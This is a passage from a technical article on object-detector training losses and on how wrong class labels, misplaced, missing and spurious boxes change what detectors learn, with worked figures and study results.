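The other reason is DFL's limited range. With steps from 0 to 15 and the coarsest grid spacing of 32 pixels, a side can be at most 480 pixels from its grid point. Jocher and colleagues trained YOLO26s with and without DFL, and the version without it had an AP 0.3 points higher on 640-pixel images and 1.3 points higher on 1,280-pixel images, with the largest gains on large objects. In another test, removing DFL from the older YOLO11s lowered AP from 47.0 to 46.4, and the L1 loss recovered only 0.2 points of that drop. Both tests used COCO's ordinary annotations, so they don't show whether DFL helps when many boxes are misplaced. YOLO26's training settings still contain a weight called "dfl", but it now applies to the L1 loss.

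### Smooth L1 and the IoU losses

After encoding, the program needs a formula that turns the difference between two boxes into a loss. Girshick chose smooth L1, which he applied to each of the four offset errors d and added up:

smooth L1(d) = 0.5 · d² if |d| < 1, and |d| − 0.5 otherwise

Smooth L1 loss gets steeper as the error grows to 1, then keeps a constant slope. A badly misplaced box therefore has no more influence on each offset than one with an error of 1. The earlier detector R-CNN used squared error, whose slope grows without limit, and Girshick noted that this can make training unstable unless the step size is carefully tuned. Plain L1 is equally steep at every error except zero.

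IoU losses compare whole boxes instead of separate coordinates. There are two common forms, 1 − IoU and −log IoU. If two boxes of width w differ only by a sideways shift of d pixels, with d less than w, then:

1 − IoU = 2d / (w + d)

The slope of this loss is 2w / (w + d)². It is largest near zero error, at 2/w, and falls to a quarter of that as d approaches w. This maximum is five times higher for a 20-pixel box than for a 100-pixel one. The slope of the logarithmic form has no upper bound, because it keeps increasing as the overlap approaches zero.

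When the boxes no longer overlap, 1 − IoU stays at 1 and its slope is zero, so the loss gives no direction in which to move the box. Generalised IoU (GIoU) solves this by including the smallest upright rectangle that contains both boxes. With C as the area of this rectangle and U as the area that the two boxes cover together, it is:

GIoU = IoU − (C − U) / C

The loss is 1 − GIoU, which ranges from 0 to 2. When a box of width w shifts only sideways, by a distance d, the loss is 2d / (w + d) at any distance, so it keeps rising after the boxes separate. Its slope is bounded for a given annotated box, and the bound is again higher for small boxes.

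Complete IoU (CIoU) adds penalties for the distance between the centres and for a difference in shape:

CIoU loss = 1 − IoU + ρ²/c² + a · v

- ρ is the distance between the two centres, and c is the diagonal of the rectangle that contains both boxes.
- v = (4/π²) · (arctan(w*/h*) − arctan(w/h))², where w* and h* are the annotated width and height, and w and h the predicted ones.
- a = v / (1 − IoU + v), so shape has more weight when the boxes already overlap well.

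The slope of CIoU's shape penalty contains the factor h/(w² + h²), which grows without limit as the predicted box shrinks. The slope of the full CIoU loss is therefore not strictly bounded, although the slopes of its other terms are bounded for a given annotated box.

### The 10-pixel error in each loss

The table gives the loss for the two annotations. The predicted box fits the object exactly in both cases, so a perfect label would give zero loss in every row except those for DFL and quality focal loss. The DFL figure is for a network that gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the two steps next to the annotated position, and the quality focal loss figure is for a class score of 0.9. For these two losses, the last column refers to the slope with respect to the network's raw outputs.

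| Loss | 100-pixel object | 20-pixel object | Ratio | Bounded slope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on the centre, in pixels | 10 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| L1 on the centre, as a fraction of a 640-pixel image | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1 | Yes |
| Smooth L1 on offsets from an anchor of the object's size | 0.005 | 0.125 | 25 | Yes |
| 1 − IoU | 0.18 | 0.67 | 3.7 | Yes |
| −log IoU | 0.20 | 1.10 | 5.5 | No |
| 1 − GIoU | 0.18 | 0.67 | 3.7 | Yes |
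| CIoU loss | 0.19 | 0.74 | 4.0 | Not always |
| DETR's box loss (5 × L1 + 2 × GIoU loss) | 0.44 | 1.41 | 3.2 | Yes |
| DFL, for one misplaced side | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | Yes |
| Quality focal loss | 0.003 | 0.50 | 150 | Yes |

GIoU gives the same loss as IoU here because the two boxes together fill the smallest rectangle that encloses them. CIoU adds only a penalty for the distance between the centres to the IoU loss, since the boxes have the same shape.

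The ratio for smooth L1 also depends on a scaling step. Girshick rescaled the annotated offsets to have a standard deviation of 1. If their original standard deviation were 0.1, the errors of 0.1 and 0.5 would become 1 and 5, and the losses would become 0.5 and 4.5. The ratio would fall from 25 to 9. The slope of the loss would be 1 at both errors, so the two wrong annotations would produce gradients of equal size with respect to the encoded offset.

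### Whose errors count most

The encoding determines how much each object's annotation errors count in training. If annotators are off by a fixed number of pixels, any encoding relative to the object's size makes the errors larger for small objects. If the errors instead grow in proportion to the object's size, a 10-pixel error on the large object corresponds to a 2-pixel error on the small one. Both errors give an IoU of 0.82 and the same anchor offset, but an L1 loss in pixels or image fractions is five times higher for the large object.

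Rounding box coordinates outwards to whole pixels can move each edge by up to a pixel, whatever the size of the box. In *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?*, Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung rounded COCO's fractional coordinates this way, then scored an ideal detector, which reproduced the original boxes exactly, against the rounded ones. It reached an AP of 100 on large objects, 97.7 on medium ones and 82.4 on small ones, which COCO defines as having an area below 32 × 32 pixels. This test measured the effect on evaluation rather than training, but an IoU loss uses the same measure of overlap. In the worst case, rounding lowers the IoU of a 100 × 100 pixel box to 0.96 and that of a 20 × 20 pixel box to 0.83.

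People who draw boxes by hand make larger errors on larger objects. For *Narrowing the Gap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) had 12,000 COCO images relabelled by annotators who only had to make clear which object each box referred to. The spread of their errors was roughly proportional to object size. The team then added random errors to all of COCO's training boxes, with a standard deviation of 10% of the object's width or height. The AP of FCOS fell by 13% on both small and large objects, and the AP of Faster R-CNN fell by 9% on small objects and 14% on large ones.

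The hand-drawn boxes themselves, by contrast, lowered AP by 11 to 13% on small objects but only 2 to 3% on large ones, compared with COCO's original boxes for the same 12,000 images. This may be because hand-drawn errors include a fixed part of a pixel or two, which the simulated errors lacked, in addition to the part that grows with the object. The evidence comes from one fairly small set of images, on which both detectors had an AP of only about 12 for small objects even with the original boxes.

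For the smallest objects, an error of a few pixels can remove the annotation from the box loss. Task-aligned assignment, which recent YOLO versions use, selects positive predictions from the grid points inside the annotated box. The finest grid has a spacing of 8 pixels, so a box narrower than that may contain no grid point, and the detector is then trained to treat the object as background. Drawing a 10-pixel object's box 3 pixels too narrow can therefore have the same effect as leaving the object unlabelled. YOLO26 widens such boxes to 16 pixels when it selects candidates, but keeps the original coordinates as the regression target. In a test on YOLO11s, this widening raised AP for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6.

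## What does each kind of wrong label make the loss reward?

If two dogs look the same to a network but one is labelled "dog" and the other "cat", no single output gives zero loss for both. The lowest average loss comes from a compromise, called the minimiser of the expected loss. Training moves the network towards this compromise unless the network has enough capacity and time to memorise the wrong labels individually. For most losses, a few lines of algebra give the minimiser for each kind of label error. These derivations describe an ideal network, so the sections below also report what researchers have observed in trained networks.

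### Wrong class

With either softmax or sigmoid outputs, cross-entropy over a group of similar-looking objects is lowest when the score for each class equals the share of labels that name it. Suppose annotators label 80% of similar-looking dogs correctly and give the other 20% some other class. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw output for a class is p − y, the score minus the target. The target for "dog" is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average slope is p − 0.8, which is zero only at p = 0.8.

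Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for random flips. If there are K classes, and annotators replace the true class with probability ω and pick any of the others with equal probability, the minimiser for class k is:

p_k = (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) · q_k + ω/(K − 1)

Here q_k is the probability of class k under correct labels. The formula pulls every class probability towards 1/K by the same proportion, so the classes keep their order as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K. With 80 classes, that limit is 98.75%. At a flip rate of 20%, an unmistakable dog still gets its highest score for "dog", but that score falls to 0.8, the share of correct labels, and every other class gets 0.0025. Olmin and Lindsten flipped 20% of the labels in a simple two-class problem, and a small network still classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly,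 compared with 99.2% without flips. Its scores were clearly less certain, however.

Flips do more harm when they all go to one similar class than when they are spread over many. If 60% of dogs have the label "cat", the loss is lowest at scores of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The same number of flips spread evenly over 79 classes would leave "dog" at 0.4 and every other class below 0.01. Ambiguous objects are misclassified at lower flip rates. If annotators label 20% of dogs "cat" but never label a cat "dog", a blurred animal that is a dog with probability 0.6 and otherwise a cat gets a score of 0.48 for "dog" and 0.52 for "cat".

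A developer watching the training loss can see less sign of trouble when all flipped labels go to one class than when they are random, even though flips to one class do more harm. *Label Noise* (2023) proves that, at a given flip rate, the entropy of the labels is lowest when all flips go to one class and highest when they spread evenly. This entropy is also the lowest average cross-entropy that a network can reach without memorising. For an unmistakable dog with 20% flips and 80 classes, it is 0.50 if all flips go to "cat" and 1.37 if they are random.

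A single flipped label has a much stronger effect than a single correct one. For the dog scored 0.95 in the earlier example, the wrong label "cat" gives a loss of 3.5 and a slope of 0.95 on the dog output. The correct label gives a loss of only 0.05 and a slope of −0.05, so it takes 19 correct labels to balance one wrong one. This agrees with the minimiser, which is 0.95 when one label in 20 is wrong. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the slope on a sigmoid dog output is about −0.0004 for a correct label and 1.1 for a wrong one, so it takes about 3,000 correct labels to balance one wrong one.

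Focal loss therefore settles at a lower score. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss preserves the order of the classes, but that the top score minimising it is below the true probability whenever that score is between 0.5 and 1. With 20% of labels wrong and γ = 2, setting the average slope of the loss to zero gives a score of 0.63 instead of 0.80. RetinaNet's weights of 0.25 for positives and 0.75 for negatives lower it further, to 0.53. With the same weights and 25% of labels wrong, the score would be exactly 0.5, a common threshold for reporting an object.

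Keeping the order of class scores for each object does not guarantee a good AP, because AP depends on how different objects rank against each other. If annotators mislabel 40% of dogs in night photographs and none in daylight, a clear dog at night gets a dog score of 0.6. A fox in daylight with a dog score of 0.7 would then rank above it.

Experiments on classifiers support the predicted drop in confidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a text classifier trained on clean labels had an average confidence 6.6 points above its accuracy. When 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels were flipped at random, its average confidence was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below its accuracy. When 20% were flipped between easily confused classes, the gap was 7.2 points. Each noisy result comes from one run, and wrong labels in the data used to calibrate the scores may account for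 part of the gap. *ProSelfLC* (2022) reports the same underconfidence in image classifiers that had not yet begun to fit the wrong labels, with a wider gap at 40% flips than at 20%.

For detectors, Ryoo and colleagues report that confidence scores tend to fall when labels are wrong and that AP may not fully reflect this.

### Misplaced box

When annotations disagree about a box coordinate, the compromise that minimizes the error depends on the regression loss. Squared error is lowest at the mean of the annotations, because its slope grows in proportion to the distance from each one. Absolute error is lowest at the median, because its slope has the same steepness at every distance and so cancels where half of the annotations lie on each side.

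Suppose five similar objects have their left edge at pixel 50, and the annotators mark it at 46, 49, 50, 51 and 54. The mean, which minimizes squared error, and the median, which minimizes absolute error, are both 50. If the last annotator had marked 84 instead, the mean would be 56 and the median still 50. But if all five had marked the edge 10 pixels too far right, both losses would train the network to make the same error.

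The box encoding can turn symmetric errors into a small bias. Faster R-CNN encodes width as a logarithm, and averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean. If half of the annotators draw a 100-pixel-wide object 80 pixels wide and the other half draw it 120 pixels wide, squared error on the logarithm is lowest when the predicted width is about 98 pixels.

An IoU loss can be lower when the predicted box matches one group of annotations than when it sits at their average position. Suppose half of the boxes for a 100-pixel-wide object are 10 pixels too far left and the other half are 10 pixels too far right. A predicted box of the correct size has an average 1 − IoU loss of 0.18 midway between the two groups and 0.17 if it matches either one. The loss rises more slowly as boxes move apart, so matching half of the annotations exactly reduces the average loss by more than the larger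 error on the other half increases it. If most annotations cluster around the true position, the box that minimises the loss stays close to it.

Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel under any of these losses. Such errors can arise from the purpose of the annotation. *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN* (2021) assumes that doctors who only want to mark a lesion's location draw boxes at least as large as the lesion, so its simulated errors only enlarge the boxes. The mean and median of such boxes are both too large.

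*Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024) gives some evidence for this difference between random and systematic errors in a trained detector. Sanner, Grauhan and colleagues trained a three-dimensional RetinaNet to find bleeding in brain scans. They shrank all training boxes by random amounts of up to 10%, enlarged them by up to 10%, or moved them by up to 10% of their size. In all three cases, the altered boxes had an average IoU of about 0.8 with the originals. On 18 scans from a hospital, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.3 fell from 0.51 to 0.46 when the boxes were shrunk or enlarged, but only to 0.50 when they were moved. At a threshold of 0.1, AP hardly changed, so the detector still found the bleeding but drew worse boxes around it.

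On 30 scans from the same collection as the training data, enlarged boxes again did more harm than moved ones, but shrunken boxes did about as much harm as moved ones. This is weak evidence because there were so few scans.

Random box errors cancel only partly in a finite dataset, and large ones also change which predictions are positive. In *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) randomly shifted and resized every training box in PASCAL VOC 2007. Faster R-CNN's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by less than one point when the errors were up to 10% of the object's size, but it fell from 77.2 to 42.5 when they were up to 40%.

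### Missing annotation

When an object has no annotation, the detector loses a positive example, and its predictions on that object can be trained toward background. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, measured the two effects separately. They removed half of the annotations from PASCAL VOC and trained Faster R-CNN normally, then again while ignoring the proposals that matched removed objects. AP was 81.3 with all annotations, 74.5 when training ignored those proposals, and 69.1 when it could use them as background. Fewer examples therefore accounted for 6.7 points of the drop and wrong background targets for 5.4. With 30% of annotations removed, the figures were 2.0 and 2.5 points.

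A single unlabelled object can produce a large loss. Suppose the detector scores the object 0.9 and a patch of real background 0.1, and both have a target of 0. The first two columns of the table show the losses from the formulas given earlier.

| Loss | Unlabelled object, score 0.9 | Real background, score 0.1 | Ratio of losses | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 2.30 | 0.105 | 22 | 9 |
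| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.87 | 0.00105 | 1,770 | 380 |

The weight α_t is the same for both candidates, so it does not affect the ratios. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes unlabelled objects as hard negatives, because their features resemble those of positive examples.

Focal loss also greatly increases the share of the total loss that comes from unlabelled objects. Suppose an image has 100,000 background candidates with a score of 0.01 and 20 candidates on an unlabelled object with a score of 0.9. The 20 candidates account for 4% of the total loss from these negatives under binary cross-entropy and more than 99% under focal loss. Detectors with focal loss do not always lose more accuracy, however. When Ryoo and colleagues combined all four kinds of error at a rate of 20%, RetinaNet, which uses focal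 loss, lost less AP than Faster R-CNN.

Sampling also affects how often unlabelled objects enter the loss. If the first stage of Faster R-CNN draws 250 negatives at random from about 6,000 anchors, and 20 of those anchors lie on an unlabelled object, fewer than one of the 20 enters the loss on average. Wu and colleagues found that missing labels hardly affected this stage. The second stage is more vulnerable to missing labels because most of its proposals are on or near objects.

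SSD, an older one-stage detector, selects negatives by their loss instead. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (Chadwick and Newman, 2019) describes its objective as the sum of the classification loss for positives, the classification loss for hard negatives, and the box loss for positives. SSD uses three hard negatives for every positive, and candidates on unlabelled objects are likely to be among them because their loss is high.

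If annotators miss a random share of similar objects, the score that minimises the average loss is below 1 by an amount that depends on the loss and its weights. The next table gives these scores, found by setting the slope of the average loss to zero. The DETR row uses the original model's class loss, which divides the "no object" term by 10.

| Classification loss | 10% missing | 20% missing | 40% missing |
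|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2, equal weights | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Focal loss with RetinaNet's weights | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Cross-entropy with DETR's weights | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These figures assume that every missing object becomes a background example. Random sampling and the use of several candidates per object would change them.

Wu and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in Faster R-CNN. After they removed 30% of the annotations, AP fell by about 5 points, but the drop was larger when they raised the score threshold for detections. The detector still ranked objects above background but gave them lower scores. On the training images it reached an AP of 84%. If it had memorised the missing 30% as background, AP would have been at most about 70%. Wu and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each class in detectors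 trained on incomplete labels.

The outcome is worse if annotators always miss the same kind of object. If they label 70% of all pedestrians but none of the distant ones, the average score may be about 0.7, but the score that minimises the loss for distant pedestrians is close to 0. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) tested a related case in video. Removing a quarter of the boxes at random lowered both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. Removing boxes from consecutive frames did considerably more harm. The paper's explanation is that this removed certain poses from the training examples.

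### Spurious box

A spurious box gives a patch of background the same training target as a real object. If the network gives the patch a score of 0.1 for "apple", the patch again has 22 times the cross-entropy loss of a real apple scored at 0.9, and 1,770 times the focal loss. Unlike a missing annotation, a spurious box also adds a box loss, which trains the network to predict the edges of an object that does not exist.

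Cross-entropy is lowest when the score for a wrong label equals the share of similar patches that have that label. If an annotator puts a box on a random piece of road and thousands of similar pieces have none, the score on road patches stays close to zero. If half of all Apple logos are labelled "apple", the "apple" score on logos settles at 0.5.

Down-weighting background makes a detector less sensitive to missing annotations but more sensitive to spurious ones. With RetinaNet's focal loss, the score for these logos would be 0.40. Under DETR's weights, which count a positive target ten times as much as "no object", the score would be 0.53 even if only 10% of the logos had the label.

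Random spurious boxes did little damage in tests. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) reports that adding pedestrian boxes at random places in street scenes affected Faster R-CNN only slightly. Ryoo and colleagues found that the AP lost to false detections on background stayed at 4.0 points with a 20% rate of spurious boxes.

Chadwick and Newman added a random box to a quarter and then to half of the images from KITTI. AP for cars fell from 0.63 to 0.56 when a quarter of the images had an added box, and to 0.59 when half did. The smaller drop at the higher rate suggests that chance differences between training runs account for part of these changes. All three studies placed the boxes at random, so they did not test the case of the logos, in which similar patches repeatedly have the same wrong label.

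### How a misplaced box changes class targets

A misplaced annotation can turn a well-placed candidate into background, as in the earlier example. The table shows how far a square object's annotation must shift, equally right and down, to change the target of a candidate that fits the object exactly.

| Change in the candidate's target | 100-pixel object | 20-pixel object |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, first stage: no longer positive (IoU 0.7) | 9.3 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
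| Faster R-CNN, second stage: becomes background (IoU 0.5) | 18.4 pixels | 3.7 pixels |
| RetinaNet: becomes background (IoU 0.4) | 24.4 pixels | 4.9 pixels |
| Faster R-CNN, first stage: becomes background (IoU 0.3) | 32.1 pixels | 6.4 pixels |

The first-stage figures do not apply to the best-matching anchor, which is always positive. In the second stage, shifting the small object's annotation by 4 pixels can cause a perfect proposal to be labeled as background. If that proposal's object score is 0.9, its classification loss is 2.3, the same as for an object with no annotation. A badly placed proposal that fits the shifted annotation becomes positive.

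This may help explain Liu and colleagues' results. When they moved and resized boxes by up to 10%, a perfect proposal kept an IoU of at least 0.66 with the annotation. With errors of up to 20%, the IoU could fall to 0.43, too low for the proposal to count as a positive. AP fell gently up to 10% and much more steeply beyond 20%, as this mechanism would predict. However, their AP also counts a detection as correct only at an IoU of 0.5 or more, so poorly learned coordinates would produce a similar pattern.

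Ryoo and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using TIDE to estimate how many points of AP a detector loses to each type of error. When 20% of boxes were misplaced, the AP lost to missed objects rose from 8.0 to 8.5 points, while the AP lost to poorly placed detections rose only from 7.0 to 7.2. That fits with misplaced boxes turning some objects into background, although such small differences could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues found that the classification accuracy of Faster R-CNN stayed high as box errors grew. These findings are compatible, because a detector can miss more objects without confusing one class with another.

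In detectors with IoU-scaled class targets, even symmetric box errors lower the class score. Annotations 10 pixels too far left and 10 pixels too far right average out to the correct coordinates, but both give a correct box the reduced class target calculated earlier, 0.82 for the 100-pixel object and 0.33 for the 20-pixel one. Binary cross-entropy would therefore push the small object's score below the common threshold of 0.5.

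In DETR, a misplaced box can change the Hungarian match. Suppose one prediction fits a dog exactly and has a probability of 0.9 for "dog", while a weaker duplicate has a probability of 0.4 and happens to coincide with an annotation 10 pixels too far right. In an image 640 pixels wide, DETR's formula gives these costs:

| | Correct prediction | Duplicate on the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 100-pixel dog | −0.46 | −0.40 |
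| 20-pixel dog | 0.51 | −0.40 |

The correct prediction has the lower matching cost for the large dog, so it keeps the match. For the small dog, the duplicate has the lower cost and is matched instead, so the correct prediction gets "no object" as its target.

Wrong class labels can also make predicted boxes less accurate. In the test by Ryoo and colleagues, wrong classes at a rate of 20% raised the error from poorly placed detections from 7.0 to 7.6, a larger increase than misplaced box labels caused. One possible reason is that Faster R-CNN can learn separate box corrections for each class. A dog labelled "cat" then trains the corrections for cats instead of those for dogs.

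### Why small objects suffer first

The two tables above show that small objects lose their positive predictions at errors that hardly affect large ones. This is also true when the box is too small. IoU falls to 0.5 when a box is 29% too narrow and 29% too short, which is an error of 29 pixels in each dimension for a 100-pixel object and about 6 pixels for a 20-pixel one.

*NBBOX* (2024), a training method for aerial and satellite images, deliberately adds random errors to the boxes to make the detector more robust. It can leave boxes below a chosen width or height unchanged because even a slight shift can separate a tiny box from its object. Small objects may also have more label errors to begin with. Penquitt and colleagues found most errors on small objects and in "don't care" regions.

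This disadvantage shrinks if errors grow in proportion to object size. The drone study tested both fixed and proportional errors, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels to imitate errors by tracking software and 10% of the object's size to imitate human errors. The two are equal for a 15-pixel drone, and the fixed error is larger for smaller drones.

Liu and colleagues used proportional errors on COCO and found that accuracy fell about equally for objects of all sizes. With errors of up to 20%, the AP of Faster R-CNN fell by 19% on small objects and 21% on large ones. With errors of up to 40%, it fell by 74% and 69%.

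## How much accuracy do wrong labels cost, and do some detectors hold up better?

In a benchmark that Ryoo and colleagues published in December 2023, Faster R-CNN lost 6% of its AP when a fifth of COCO's training annotations named the wrong class. It lost 29% when all four kinds of error occurred at that rate. The benchmark also compares several detectors and backbones. A backbone is the part of the network that turns the image into features, from which later layers predict classes and boxes.

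The team corrupted a set share of the annotations at random and trained each detector for 12 passes over the images. They picked each wrong class from the other classes with equal probability, so the same method works on any dataset. They developed a new method for misplacing boxes because they considered the errors in earlier simulations too strong.

### The cost of each kind of error

The table shows how many points of AP Faster R-CNN lost, starting from 37.4 with the original labels.

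| Error | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misplaced box | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Missing annotation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Spurious box | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the four rows above | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| All four kinds together | 1.7 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 |

Wrong class labels at a 5% rate reduced accuracy as much as spurious boxes at a 20% rate. Ryoo and colleagues suggest that a wrong class also disrupts what the detector learns from correct labels, while the other errors have less effect beyond their own object. A dog labelled "cat" does train the detector to raise its "cat" score and lower its "dog" score when it should do the opposite.

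People tend to confuse similar classes, and flipping each class to one other class does more harm than this benchmark's uniform flips. In their 2019 study of KITTI's street scenes, Chadwick and Newman replaced every class label in a chosen share of images with the next class on the list. AP for cars fell from 0.63 to 0.51 with a quarter of the images corrupted, and to 0.39 with half. Misplacing boxes at the same rates lowered it to 0.58 and 0.50. Their detector may also have been more sensitive than most, since it was a small SSD-type network trained from scratch on only 5,985 images.

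Three studies of missing annotations gave similar results. With half of the boxes deleted, Chadwick and Newman's detector lost 18% of its AP, and Faster R-CNN lost 15% in the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier. In *Every human makes mistakes*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Michielsen (2024) also measured a 15% loss for YOLOv8 on PASCAL VOC 2012, but only a 4% loss with 30% of the boxes deleted. All three studies deleted boxes at random, which is milder than overlooking the same kind of object every time.

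Spurious boxes usually do the least harm. In Michielsen's tests, YOLOv8's AP on PASCAL VOC stayed between 0.534 and 0.545 as small random boxes were added, up to one for every two real annotations. He concludes that the boxes have a regularising effect, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. However, AP did not clearly rise, so the result shows only that the boxes did no measurable harm. But Faster R-CNN lost 18% of its AP when spurious boxes numbered only 10% of the real ones, and its results fluctuated at higher rates. YOLOv8 also lost up to 25% on a set of 1,116 brain scans when the spurious boxes were large. Both of these exceptions come from single training runs.

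In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023) also found that surplus boxes had the least effect. They made these boxes by copying real annotations to random places. They tested Faster R-CNN and two versions of YOLOv3 on real traffic photographs, simulated traffic scenes and chest X-rays, and trained each combination 20 times.

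Adding one error to 10% or 30% of the images did not significantly change accuracy. In the traffic photographs, which have about seven objects each, one error in 10% of the images affects only 1.4% of the annotations. When 10% or 30% of all annotations were then corrupted instead, every kind of error except surplus boxes had a significant effect on accuracy.

### Errors that AP barely registers

AP treats a bus reported as a truck and a person reported as a train as equally wrong. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues consider this unsuitable for self-driving cars, so they propose a score called Object Precision Delta (OPD), which groups classes into broader categories, such as vehicles. A false detection counts half if its class is wrong but its category is right, and double if the category is wrong too. For a detector trained on faulty labels, OPD also leaves out objects that the same network got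 wrong after training on clean labels.

With 10% wrong classes, AP for one version of YOLOv3 on the traffic photographs fell from 0.43 to 0.39, while OPD fell from 0.49 to 0.34. With 10% wrong boxes, AP for the other version fell from 0.44 to 0.43, within the margin of error, but OPD fell from 0.59 to 0.51. The wrong boxes apparently led the detector to confuse categories. The paper's explanation is that objects in one category have similar sizes, so a box of the wrong size can make a traffic light resemble a vehicle. This seems to happen mostly with small objects such as people and stop signs.

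The small change in AP may also reflect how these boxes were made. The program moved each one to a random position in the image and shrank it by 30%, so many would have missed their object completely. Each miss amounts to a missing annotation plus a spurious box, the two kinds of error that reduced AP the least in Ryoo and colleagues' benchmark.

### Do different errors reinforce each other?

In the benchmark's combined setting, each kind of error occurs at the stated rate, so "20%" means about 80 errors for every 100 objects. If the errors fall independently, only 51% of objects keep a correct annotation (0.8³). It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy drops more than it does with any single kind of error at 20%.

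Ryoo and colleagues infer that different kinds of label error act independently at low rates and reinforce each other at high ones. At a 5% error rate, combining them lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, close to the 1.9-point sum of their separate effects. At 20%, the combined drop is 10.8 points, compared with a sum of 6.6.

The same numbers would result if each additional error did more damage as the labels got worse, whatever its kind. A fairer test compares mixed errors with a single kind at the same total amount of noise. Four kinds at 5% each produce about 20 errors per 100 objects and lower accuracy by 1.7 points. A single kind at 20% produces as many errors and lowers accuracy by 1.65 points on average, so mixing did no extra harm at this level. The claimed synergy appears at 80 errors per 100 objects, but the benchmark has no run with a single kind of error at that level, so the same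 comparison can't be made there.

Faster R-CNN lost more accuracy with each ten-point increase in the combined rate. It lost 4.3 points as the rate rose from 0 to 10%, then 6.5, 10.4 and 15.2 points over the next three steps to 40%.

One result does suggest that the different kinds of label error interact. False detections on background lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the detector was trained on clean labels, by at most 4.0 points with any single kind of error at 20%, and by 7.2 points in the combined setting. Wrong classes, misplaced boxes and missing annotations may together make objects harder to distinguish from background than any of them does alone, though the larger amount of noise could also explain the increase.

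Chadwick and Newman also combined misplaced, missing and spurious boxes. With each at 25%, AP fell by 0.172, while the separate losses add up to 0.157. At 50%, the figures were 0.312 and 0.280. The combined loss exceeded the sum by only about 10%, compared with 64% in the COCO benchmark at 20%. Their mixture had no wrong classes, which might be the errors that interact with the others. Testing two or more kinds of error at a fixed total rate would settle this, but neither study did so.

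### Misplaced boxes under a strict measure

A detector trained on badly drawn boxes can still find nearly every object. In *A Novel Benchmark for Refinement of Noisy Localization Labels in Autolabeled Datasets*, Bär, Uhrig and colleagues (2023) moved each side of every training box in PASCAL VOC 2012 by a random amount proportional to the object's size. At a noise strength of 0.5, each side could move by up to a quarter of the box's width or height. They trained Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that refines its boxes in three steps, and tested it on clean labels.

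| Noise strength | Mean IoU of noisy and original boxes | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | AP at IoU 0.8 | AP at IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 81.1 | 71.4 | 57.7 | 27.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 81.0 | 70.1 | 54.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 80.5 | 67.7 | 47.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 79.3 | 63.0 | 35.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 75.2 | 45.3 | 13.3 | 0.4 |

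The worst labels reduce AP by 7% at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 and eliminate almost all of it at 0.9. Errors in random directions should largely cancel in the box loss, so the collapse at 0.9 more likely comes from how the detector assigns proposals as positives or background. Cascade R-CNN chooses positives in three steps, with IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. When the noisy boxes have a mean IoU of 0.66 with the true boxes, a proposal that fits its object exactly will often count as background in the last two steps. Other detectors may therefore lose less AP at strict thresholds.

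Michielsen saw a similar pattern in YOLOv8, which has no such cascade. With half of the boxes misplaced, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.95 fell from 0.14 to 0.025. With 40% misplaced, AP averaged over all ten thresholds was only 10% lower.

Noise strengths from different studies are hard to compare. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, errors of up to 40% cut Faster R-CNN's AP at an IoU of 0.5 by almost half. Bär and colleagues found a far smaller drop for Cascade R-CNN at a noise strength of 0.5. The mean IoU between the noisy and original boxes is a better common scale, but few papers report it.

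### Which detector is most robust?

How well a detector holds up against wrong labels depends on the measure. Ryoo and colleagues trained detectors with the same ResNet-50 backbone on all four kinds of error together, and the table gives each detector's AP. ATSS is a one-stage detector that computes a separate IoU threshold for each object when it chooses positives.

| Detector | AP, clean | AP at 20% | Points lost at 20% | Share lost at 20% | AP at 40% |
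|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 26.6 | 10.8 | 29% | 1.0 |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 27.6 | 8.9 | 24% | 1.8 |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 29.7 | 6.8 | 19% | 9.0 |
| ATSS | 39.4 | 32.4 | 7.0 | 18% | 11.8 |
| DINO | 49.0 | 36.5 | 12.5 | 26% | 15.5 |

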